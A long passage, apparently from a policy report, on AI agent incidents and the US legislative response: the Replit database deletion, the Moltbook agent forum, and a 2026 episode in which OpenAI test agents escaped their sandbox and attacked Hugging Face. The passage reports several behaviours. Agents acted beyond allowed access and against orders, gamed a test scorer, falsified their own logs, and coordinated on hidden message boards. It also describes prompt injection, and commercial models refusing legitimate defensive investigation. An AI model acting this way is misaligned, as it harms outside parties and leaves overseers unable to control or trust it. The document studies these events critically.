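Some of the coverage did use the language of warnings, such as TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, but the warning in that headline is about a way of writing software. The Fast Company article likewise cautioned that vibe coders might overestimate their tools. SaaStr ended with a long list of things the industry still needed, including shared security standards, better audit trails and monitoring of agents for unusual behavior, but did not call for any new law.

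Treating the event as a fault was reasonable, because the separate databases would have prevented the loss. However, separate databases only limit the damage a disobedient agent can do, without making it more obedient. Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing conversations had the same limitation. SaaStr noticed this and wrote that the planning mode would not truly enforce a freeze, a problem it considered unsolved on all such platforms. Palisade had found models ignoring plain orders in its shutdown tests that year, so Lemkin's experience could have served as an example from outside the laboratory.

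### A forum where only agents could post

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. Its creator, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, modeled it on Reddit but meant for only AI agents to post and for people to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's files, passwords and online accounts.

An owner gives an OpenClaw agent a personality by writing a text file called SOUL.md. Every few hours, the software wakes the agent, which reads the Moltbook forum and decides whether to post. The owner can also tell it to post something immediately. Within days of its launch, Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents.

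One agent on Moltbook seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, while others seemed to be discussing whether they were conscious or announcing the end of the age of humans. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* recounts that after an agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", others proposed a private language for agents. Elon Musk called the forum "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to escape human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

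*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of posts and comments from 27,269 agents on Moltbook and found that friendly sentiment toward humans outweighed hostile sentiment by 21 to 1. People who saw only the screenshots that spread on X would have had a very different impression.

### Who wrote the posts?

Investigators soon found that people could impersonate agents. Schlicht had used an AI system to write all of the site's code, and the security company Wiz discovered that he had left the database open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site did not check whether a poster was an AI system, and outsiders could edit existing posts.

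Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Its figures show who owned the agents, but not who wrote the posts. Someone with 88 agents might have written all the posts for them or left them to run by themselves.

Harlan Stewart, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced several viral screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that were not on Moltbook. According to Business Today (2026), *MIT Technology Review* found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post about private spaces that Karpathy shared. Platformer lists other fakes, such as a post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details.

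The most ambitious attempt to measure human influence over the whole site used the timing of posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent running on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner who steps in will disturb the pattern. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

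An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human involvement. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3% fell in the first group and 54.8% in the second. Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and found that none of these agents had clearly autonomous timing.

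This evidence is weaker than the precise percentages make it seem. An agent may post irregularly because its computer was off or it found nothing to answer. Li found that the timing scores matched neither promotional language nor the characteristics of the owners' accounts.

Li therefore relied mainly on a 44-hour shutdown that followed the discovery of the open database. The site reset every agent's key, and Li argues that agents under human direction came back first because their owners had to reconnect them. Elsewhere, Li contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents, which Li says needed no reconnecting and came back before the owners did.

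The evidence about hostile posts has a similar problem. Hostile posts fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, which Li takes as a sign that people had been prompting agents to write them. But use of the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions, fell almost fourfold, more than mentions of Crustafarianism or consciousness did. Novelty wearing off could explain much of these declines.

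There is also some evidence that agents wrote many of the strange posts themselves. The writer Scott Alexander connected his own agent to Moltbook, and it wrote posts much like the others. Platformer adds that Claude, the model behind many of the agents, was already known to drift into discussions of consciousness when it talked to copies of itself. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher who had also found the open database, suspected that people were behind some of the most viral posts, but in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* he called the extent of human involvement "close to impossible to measure".

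The famous screenshots were bad evidence of what agents do unprompted, even though agents probably wrote much of the forum. Proof that an agent had written a manifesto would not have shown that it acted unprompted. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners' files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent whose owner has told it to be a revolutionary is following instructions when it calls for a revolution. Moltbook's readers could not see these files, so they could not tell whether an agent was obeying its owner.

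### From uprising to hype

The coverage turned skeptical within a week. On February 2, Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, described the site as "mostly just a hall of mirrors". *MIT Technology Review* called it AI theater, and Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) repeated the magazine's judgment that even posts by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". Headlines such as The Hans India's *Moltbook's 'AI Uprising' Buzz Debunked* followed. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 went furthest, writing that "everything about Moltbook is hype".

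Some people had a financial reason to spread alarming posts. A cryptocurrency linked to the forum rose by 1,800%, and several posts about agents wanting privacy appear to have been advertisements for commercial services. People therefore had better grounds to suspect that the posts were publicity than they had with Sydney, although those who stood to gain were mostly traders and app sellers.

Karpathy also changed his tone and called the forum "a dumpster fire", but his concern was security. An agent that reads a post may follow instructions hidden in it, an attack known as prompt injection. Someone could write a post telling agents to send their owners' passwords to a stranger, and some agents might comply. The danger was greater because people could post as agents.

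For that reason, a few observers still treated Moltbook as a warning even though they doubted the posts. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, called it a "wake-up call" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Stewart, who had helped expose the fakes, told Fortune (2026) that agents that could carry out tasks autonomously were "not science fiction" and that companies were quickly progressing toward more powerful ones. These arguments concerned what agents could do or what attackers could do to them, and did not depend on the agents plotting. The debunking therefore did not refute them, but it did remove the dramatic story that had made people pay attention.

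Schlicht's team fixed the security flaws in the database just over three hours after Wiz first made contact. The site later added a puzzle meant to keep humans from posting, and Meta bought Moltbook in March.

### What was missing

The Replit deletion harmed a customer who had chosen to use the agent and who got his data back. Someone who had not made that choice, such as a company whose records another firm's agent had erased, would have been harder to satisfy with a refund. On Moltbook, Schlicht's insecure database exposed the email addresses and private messages of thousands of people, but the agents' manifestos do not seem to have hurt anyone.

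No frontier developer was clearly at fault in either event. Replit's agent ran on language models from other companies, and Masad's fixes changed the product around the model. Schlicht, the makers of OpenClaw, several model developers and the agents' 17,000 owners shared responsibility for Moltbook. The events differed most in the quality of the evidence. There is good evidence that Replit's agent broke a direct order without anyone prompting it to, but Moltbook's most alarming posts were either of doubtful origin or plainly written by people.

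Only the first of the five questions has a firm answer. The public did see the conduct of Replit's agent as the problem, though people soon also blamed Replit's design and Lemkin's trust in the agent. People blamed Moltbook's agents for a few days, then blamed the humans behind them.

It is unclear whether any lawmaker cited either event or based a proposal on one. The Replit deletion happened while California's legislators were still working on SB 53, so they could have cited it. But when the Assembly's privacy committee described models evading human oversight seven weeks later, in September, all its examples came from research settings.

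SB 53 would probably not have made either event reportable. Its deception clause covers models that deceive their own developers, whereas Replit's agent misled a customer about a contact list. Moltbook's main proven failure was a badly secured website. Legislators responding to these events might more naturally have turned to consumer protection or data security rules, which need not place any duty on the companies that train frontier models.

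## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unlike Jason Lemkin, who had chosen to use the Replit agent that deleted his database, Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. It reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible.

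Most of what we know comes from Hugging Face's notice of July 16, OpenAI's admission of July 21 and two long reports published on August 26. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but it set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their text.

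### The agents' assignment

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. Academic researchers had published it in May (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). In each task, the agent receives a description of a known flaw in real software and must turn it into a working attack on a test copy. The agent proves that the attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag.

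According to Wijk and colleagues, agents were instructed to use only the flaw named in their task and told that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to attack through the named flaw, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. An agent given an impossible task could either give up or look for a way to cheat. OpenAI calculated that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves came from the 198 unsolved tasks.

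OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking work, because the classifiers would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives models in its products and the second model that reviews those models' risky actions. They had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through an internal service that fetched it from the internet. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a system the company did not monitor by default.

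About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI says it never meant to release this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its safeguards on. The attack was spontaneous, because nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside company, but since most of them ran on a research model, it is not a clear case of a product misbehaving while a customer was using it.

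### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents had begun communicating two months earlier, during training. On May 12 an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the software service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. By May 26 some had used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around then an OpenAI team saw signs of both the messages and the internet access.

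On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents working on ExploitGym and saw that they were using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI said its incident-response leaders had not understood how significant the message board was.

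The agents set up a new board the next day. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on it, all meant to be working in isolation, and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Agents also found a new way onto the internet, where one of them found working login credentials for Hugging Face on July 10. They used these together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. About 700 agents joined the attack, and at its height more than 90% of those active on the board were taking part.

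OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were involved. Its own alarm went off on July 19, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials during the cleanup and learned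 that Hugging Face had already canceled them.

### Two announcements, five days apart

On July 16 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model the attacker had used, but thought it might have been a commercial model stripped of its safeguards or a freely downloadable one. Readers would therefore naturally have assumed that a criminal was directing the attack, which would have made it a case of misuse.

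Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered this notice on July 20 and called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. A journalist at the *Hindustan Times* later wrote that "no one really cared" about the notice, which is an exaggeration, but the reaction was small compared with what followed OpenAI's admission on July 21. Broadcasters said that OpenAI's technology had broken out of its training environment or acted on its own. By July 24, two members of Congress had introduced a bill, and *TIME* was reporting that many people called the event a "warning shot".

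The damage to Hugging Face was the same on both dates, but by July 21 people knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack and that no human had ordered it. Both facts probably affected the response, and their effects are hard to separate. If a customer had used OpenAI's model to rob Hugging Face, OpenAI's name would still have drawn attention, but the story would have been about crime.

OpenAI also revised its account as it learned more. OpenAI (2026) first described one of the models as "pre-release", then added on July 28 that it was a research prototype the company had never planned to release. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends such corrections because dated changes let readers see what a company knew at each point. However, people who read only the first version could have thought that the model mainly responsible for the attack was about to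 go on sale.

### Answers, or a way to fool the scorer?

OpenAI admitted that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. After reconstructing about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, Hugging Face also concluded that the agent was trying to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

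Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right flag for any task without attacking anything. But the ExploitGym paper, which they had read, led them to believe that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the named flaw. They wanted to fool this scorer, and they hoped Hugging Face might hold records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

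These agents had broken into Hugging Face to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. Any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

Wijk and colleagues' explanation of the main attack is probably better than Hugging Face's. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from actions. Their explanation also accounts for why agents that could already calculate their flags kept going. But the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that these agents made errors, often sided with the agents they were reading about, and could have been deceptive without the researchers noticing.

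OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Different agents may well have had different goals, since some were asking for test material on Hugging Face as early as July 8 and others later took a private archive of it. In either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

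Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents' research. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. This is still an attempt to deceive an operator, though it is less alarming than hiding from the people who could switch the agents off.

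### Had OpenAI lost control?

Several people Booth interviewed for *TIME* thought so, or thought the event showed how it could happen. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. The anonymous OpenAI employee said that models had got out of sandboxes before and that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, agreed that developers needed stronger containment but wanted people to prepare for a time when even the best practices would not be enough.

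These interviews took place before the public knew about the earlier escapes. The August reports strengthen the argument because they show that fixing the known flaws did not end the conduct. OpenAI had closed the agents' route to the internet by July 6, but they had another by July 8. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found security keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the same service.

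OpenAI nevertheless halted the ExploitGym tests soon after it began investigating the July 19 alert. Within hours it had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by July 25 it had stopped all use of the main model. The attack was probably closer to a "deviation" than to "bounded" loss of control on the scale that Stix and her colleagues proposed, because the harm was limited and the agents were not very hard to contain.

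OpenAI's difficulty was in noticing what the agents were doing. Agents were on the internet for eleven days before the alarm that led OpenAI to respond. By then the attack on Hugging Face had ended, partly because so many agents had stopped for unknown reasons. An operator that can switch off its agents but doesn't know what they are doing has only partial control. If the agents had got into a hospital's network, they might have hurt someone within a few hours.

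After the reports came out, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The investigator was writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk.

### A badly built sandbox

Hobbhahn's question assumes that OpenAI had seriously tried to contain the model. Security specialists doubted this from the start. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, experts had told TechCrunch that the agent might not have been able to "go rogue" without a weakness in the security around the test. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that one with a link to a software service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often keep critical systems physically disconnected from the internet.

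*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) makes this case in the most detail, using OpenAI's own report. OpenAI put its agents in separate containers but let them all read from and write to one shared service, and many of them used the same login. The original message board therefore required no hacking. Horatau, a security engineer, says his field has spent thirty years learning to assume sandboxes will fail, and so to put further barriers and alarms behind them. In his view, OpenAI took a model trained to find weaknesses, told it to persist, and was surprised when it used the weaknesses it found.

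The August reports support most of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the alerts that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on June 27, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened.

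OpenAI's report also describes a problem that a better sandbox would not fix. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment, and did so more often as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke into the place where OpenAI kept it, copied it and received a reward. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

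Training is OpenAI's responsibility too, so we can reasonably call the whole incident human error. But the gap in the sandbox explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them attacked a company after recognizing that it was out of bounds. Like Replit's separate databases, a better sandbox would have restricted what the agents could reach without addressing why they misbehaved.

Better instructions might have helped a lot. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models targeted forbidden infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Giving the models the software and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut that rate by more than 99%. Google DeepMind had found something similar in its shutdown tests. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

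### The publicity argument

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times (*'Primarily a PR story'*) that the affair was part of a campaign OpenAI had been running since 2019, when it announced its GPT-2 model and at first held back the full version as too dangerous. OpenAI says its technology is dangerous, he said, but also wants people to conclude that the technology is powerful and deserves investment and "privileged regulatory status".

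Others objected to the tone of OpenAI's statement. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that it was a PR announcement first and a "mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, noticed that both companies came out of it looking great. Johannes Klingebiel, who researches media in Bavaria, thought that saying an AI had gone rogue shifted the blame from the company to its model.

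The July 21 statement gave them plenty of material. Its headline was about a partnership, and the text praised the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", invited security teams to apply for access to them, and ended with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive.

Publicity, however, is a poor explanation for the event. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that it was involved, and had found the address of an OpenAI computer among the evidence. OpenAI probably couldn't have kept the matter quiet for long, even though, as Booth reported, no law required it to disclose. The August report then detailed how staff had let the test continue after an alert and how the agents had escaped again a day after the test resumed. A company might publish those details to look candid, but probably not to look competent. Hutchins himself accepted that the break-in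 was real, but thought the publicity distracted people from the main issue, which was OpenAI's recklessness.

Thickstun also expected AI to make computer systems safer if attackers and defenders had comparable models. Hugging Face's experience partly supports him. It detected the attack with the help of AI, and its analysis agents did in hours what would usually have taken days. But the commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Defenders may therefore not have the same access to AI models as attackers when they need it.

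Gary Marcus, who had called for a pause after Sydney, partly agreed with several of these arguments. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he pointed out that OpenAI had turned its guardrails off, so the attack showed how bad things could get rather than what customers should expect. He repeated an engineer's remark that OpenAI's account "reads like marketing". He was also somewhat reassured that the system was only trying to cheat on a test and had not invented a goal of its own.

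Marcus still thought the attack should be a wake-up call. He argued that similar attacks would follow because every guardrail built so far can be broken. He wanted the industry to slow down or pause, but thought it would do so only if the law clearly held companies liable for the harm they cause.

Most of his caveats have held up, but the August reports undermine his statement that the system "was following instructions". The agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, but by means that their instructions ruled out. Safety researchers have warned for years about something close to this, and it does not require an AI system with ambitions of its own.

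### The case in October that people had exaggerated

By the autumn, some people were saying the agents had formed civilizations. In a response on October 25, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Higgins (2026) wrote that early reactions had been hysterical and that journalists had repeated "AI company ad copy". He argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server when they should not have been able to reach one.

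He is right that "civilization" is too strong a word for four days of messages about cheating on a test. He also objects to a post by Representative Ted Lieu, who wrote that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". Lieu's wording is overdramatic, but Wijk and colleagues do describe a basis for each phrase. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, though it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents near the end of their own tasks sometimes agreed to experiments that could make them fail, so that the others could learn from the result.

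Higgins is wrong to say that the agents were "coordinating with each other as they were instructed to do". OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, and nobody there told them to build the message board or use it. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, which probably made them more inclined to cooperate elsewhere, and once on the board they did receive instructions from other agents. Higgins also rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking", although the agents discussed in their reasoning how to fool the scorer and used other people's credentials to enter private systems.

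Higgins's complaint about the independent investigation is stronger. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the damage went or how well the company responded, and these subjects matter most to anyone who blames OpenAI. But Higgins calls the investigators' report the only working one, overlooking OpenAI's own, which covers all three subjects. Nobody has to take the company's word, but its admissions of failure are more believable than its praise for its models, and those admissions support Higgins's view that the restrictions were inadequate.

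Higgins quotes the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who worries that people who build and deploy AI systems will avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but not to doubt that the agents broke their instructions, because a company can be at fault for what its system did even when the system disobeyed.

### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents, but other incidents make this account harder to accept.

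In April Anthropic had disclosed that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained access it was not supposed to have. According to Booth, the company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. On July 20, the day before its admission about Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had shut down a different internal model that had escaped its sandbox. At the end of July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu.

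The UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers had criticized the blackmail study a year earlier, also had to publish an incident report about agents acting without permission during its own hacking tests. Wijk and colleagues cite the report when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. According to Dubach, OpenAI said the incidents at the institute and at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

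These disclosures should weaken the idea that one company invented or inflated a story to sell its products, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and the institute is a government body with no model to sell. The disclosures do much less to weaken the argument about human error. Anthropic's tests were also misconfigured, so someone who thinks OpenAI built a poor sandbox can conclude that other testers build poor ones too.

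The dismissals continued even after Anthropic's disclosure about the three organizations. Horatau, writing a month later, used OpenAI's own evidence to argue that the fault lay in the company's security. Almost three months after the disclosure, Higgins was still accusing journalists of spreading the industry's advertising.

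## What US lawmakers did after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI admitted on July 21, 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, that would regulate frontier developers. Each bill has sponsors from both parties and would let a federal department order a company to stop running a model. By early December, the full House had not voted on either bill, and Congress had passed no rules for frontier developers.

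### Proposals that came first

Both bills must have taken more than two days to write. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act was in draft before either company disclosed the break-in.

Most of the FRONTIER Act, which runs to more than fifty pages, comes from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published that draft in early June. The bill's text is dated July 22, so its sponsors had time to add a sentence or two about OpenAI. Representative Scott Peters said he had supported the draft "so we could develop a better bill", according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Peters among six sponsors, three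 from each party.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the June draft's sections on frontier models borrowed heavily from laws in California and New York and from a bill that was about to become law in Illinois. Only the Illinois bill required outside audits, so it was the closest model for the audits in the federal draft. The draft also protected employees who reported violations. If their company retaliated, they could get their jobs back along with double back pay, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

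Senator Mark Warner proposed his plan for testing AI models before OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu and Obernolte had already introduced a package of more than twenty earlier AI proposals on April 27, and Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers had been in committee since May 2025.

The attack therefore did more to publicize the two July bills than to shape their content. Politico covered the House bill under the headline *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a headline the bill probably would not have received a month earlier.

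### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would require companies to keep the means to shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The government would not have a switch of its own, despite what the bill's title suggests.

The House text of the bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer that technology to outside users and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would revise both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

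A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of one. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
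- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After a covered incident, Homeland Security could order a response proportionate to the danger, such as slowing the model down or disabling one capability. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where possible and let officials check that it had complied. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

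AI safety groups welcomed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guaranteed that companies could shut down their most powerful models when humans lost control of them (quoted in Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

### Would it have covered the attack?

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the bill's sponsors said it would address the OpenAI incident, as well as future cases in which "deployed" models go rogue. But the main model in the attack had not been deployed, and the attack began in a test. Both facts are problems under the bill's wording.

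The bill covers only incidents that happen outside red-teaming or "other structured testing", and the agents were working on ExploitGym tasks throughout the attack. The best argument that the attack is covered is that the bill requires red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment". OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's servers, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached them. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue, probably successfully, that the agents were still trying to pass a structured test.

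The bill also applies to technology that a company offers to others, but most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but the bill counts revenue from the previous calendar year. A literal reading would exempt any model released in 2026 until at least January 2027, because it could not have earned $500 million in 2025. Regulators could avoid this by treating a company's successive models as one technology, but they would have to write that into their rules.

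If Congress removed both obstacles, the attack would fit the bill's description of loss of control fairly well, because the agents behaved contrary to their instructions, arguably in what the bill calls a "high-stakes context". The attack would fit the other categories less easily, because nobody died, the agents are not known to have resisted a shutdown, and the records they falsified were meant to fool a scorer that OpenAI wasn't using.

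Coverage under the bill may not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, so its report would have been due on August 3, almost two weeks after OpenAI told the public. An emergency order would have come after the break-in ended, and the bill does not require companies to monitor their agents.

An amended version of the bill might have led to an earlier report. In late May, an OpenAI team saw signs that agents had reached the internet during training, though training does not clearly count as testing. If the bill had covered unreleased models and regulators had treated the episode as a loss of control, a report would have been due in June, a month before the attack.

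Tom's Hardware raised the problem of testing when the bill appeared. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still listed it as a question for Lieu. The exclusion may be a drafting mistake, since the sponsors wrote it before they knew about the attack. They could fix it by excluding only behavior that a test was designed to elicit, as California did with its deception clause.

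### The FRONTIER Act and its audits

The FRONTIER Act would be more likely to cover an event like the Hugging Face attack, though its official summary doesn't mention the attack. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whether or not the developer has released them. The House text puts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

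All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they release a new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A developer would count as "large" if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had done so. About every three months, they would have to send the government an assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

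A company can pass a yearly audit of this kind by carefully following a poor plan. The bill therefore adds a second check for "very large" developers, which took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the three years. They would have to hire an independent, government-licensed verification organization to judge whether the plan itself was good enough.

These organizations could see unredacted records and interview staff. They would report at least every six months and would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the secretary of commerce. They could lose their license if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill makes them immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the developer chooses and pays them. The bill bars any organization that cannot show its independence from the industry, but an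 organization paid by the developer still has a reason to please it.

The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes emergency powers that would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
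|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside the company | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| Incidents during tests | Excluded | Excluded only if the model deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit this |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who could order a stop | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Grounds for the order | A covered incident has happened | An imminent risk of catastrophe |
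| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| State laws | No general preemption | No new duties for developers on three subjects |

The FRONTIER Act makes any loss of control reportable but does not define the term, so whether it covered the Hugging Face case would depend on how regulators read it. OpenAI could have said that it never lost control, since it stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing. In early July, OpenAI's investigators learned that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If regulators had read the term broadly enough to include this, a report filed within the 72-hour deadline would have reached the government at about the time OpenAI resumed testing, several days before the attack on Hugging Face.

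Even then, OpenAI would have had to recognize the episode as a loss of control. The audits might have helped more, because an outsider with access to OpenAI's records could have asked why the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default.

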